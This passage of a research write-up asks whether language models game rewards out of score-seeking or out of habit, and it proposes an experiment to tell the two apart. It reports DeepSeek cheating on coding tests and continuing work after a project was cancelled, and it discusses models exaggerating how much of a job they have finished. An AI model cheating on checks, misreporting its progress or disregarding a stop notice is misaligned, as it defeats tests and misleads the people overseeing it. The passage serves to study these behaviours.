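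Some results don't clearly fit either view. In the programming problem that DeepSeek could fully pass only by cheating, an honest solution passed five of the six tests. The model cheated more often when one failure meant no reward than when five passes earned five sixths of it, so the reward mattered. But the exact amount of partial credit made no difference, which is odd if the model was weighing rewards. On the dashboard task, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working after a notice that the project was cancelled and needed no more work, though there was no obvious reward for continuing. The researchers think that DeepSeek may care about solving the problem for its own sake, but a habit of finishing tasks could equally explain why it kept working.

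Both sides could be right about different settings. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could have been pursuing a score even if the same models' faults in ordinary use are habits. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and most of their tests involved coding.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using two copies of a model that tends to exaggerate how much of a job it has finished. One copy would learn from invented documents that graders reward exaggeration and users want frank reports, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then do everyday tasks, and half of the tasks would include a note that a grader will score the result.

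| Explanation | No grader mentioned | Grader mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Both copies exaggerate equally | Both copies exaggerate equally |
| Pursuit of reward only when the model expects a grade | Both copies exaggerate equally | The copies differ |
| Pursuit of reward everywhere | The copies differ | The copies differ |

Mentioning a grader might trigger a habit that makes both copies exaggerate more. But the copies would differ from each other only if the model used its beliefs about the grader's preferences. If they did not differ, the researchers would still have to check that both copies remembered the documents while working.
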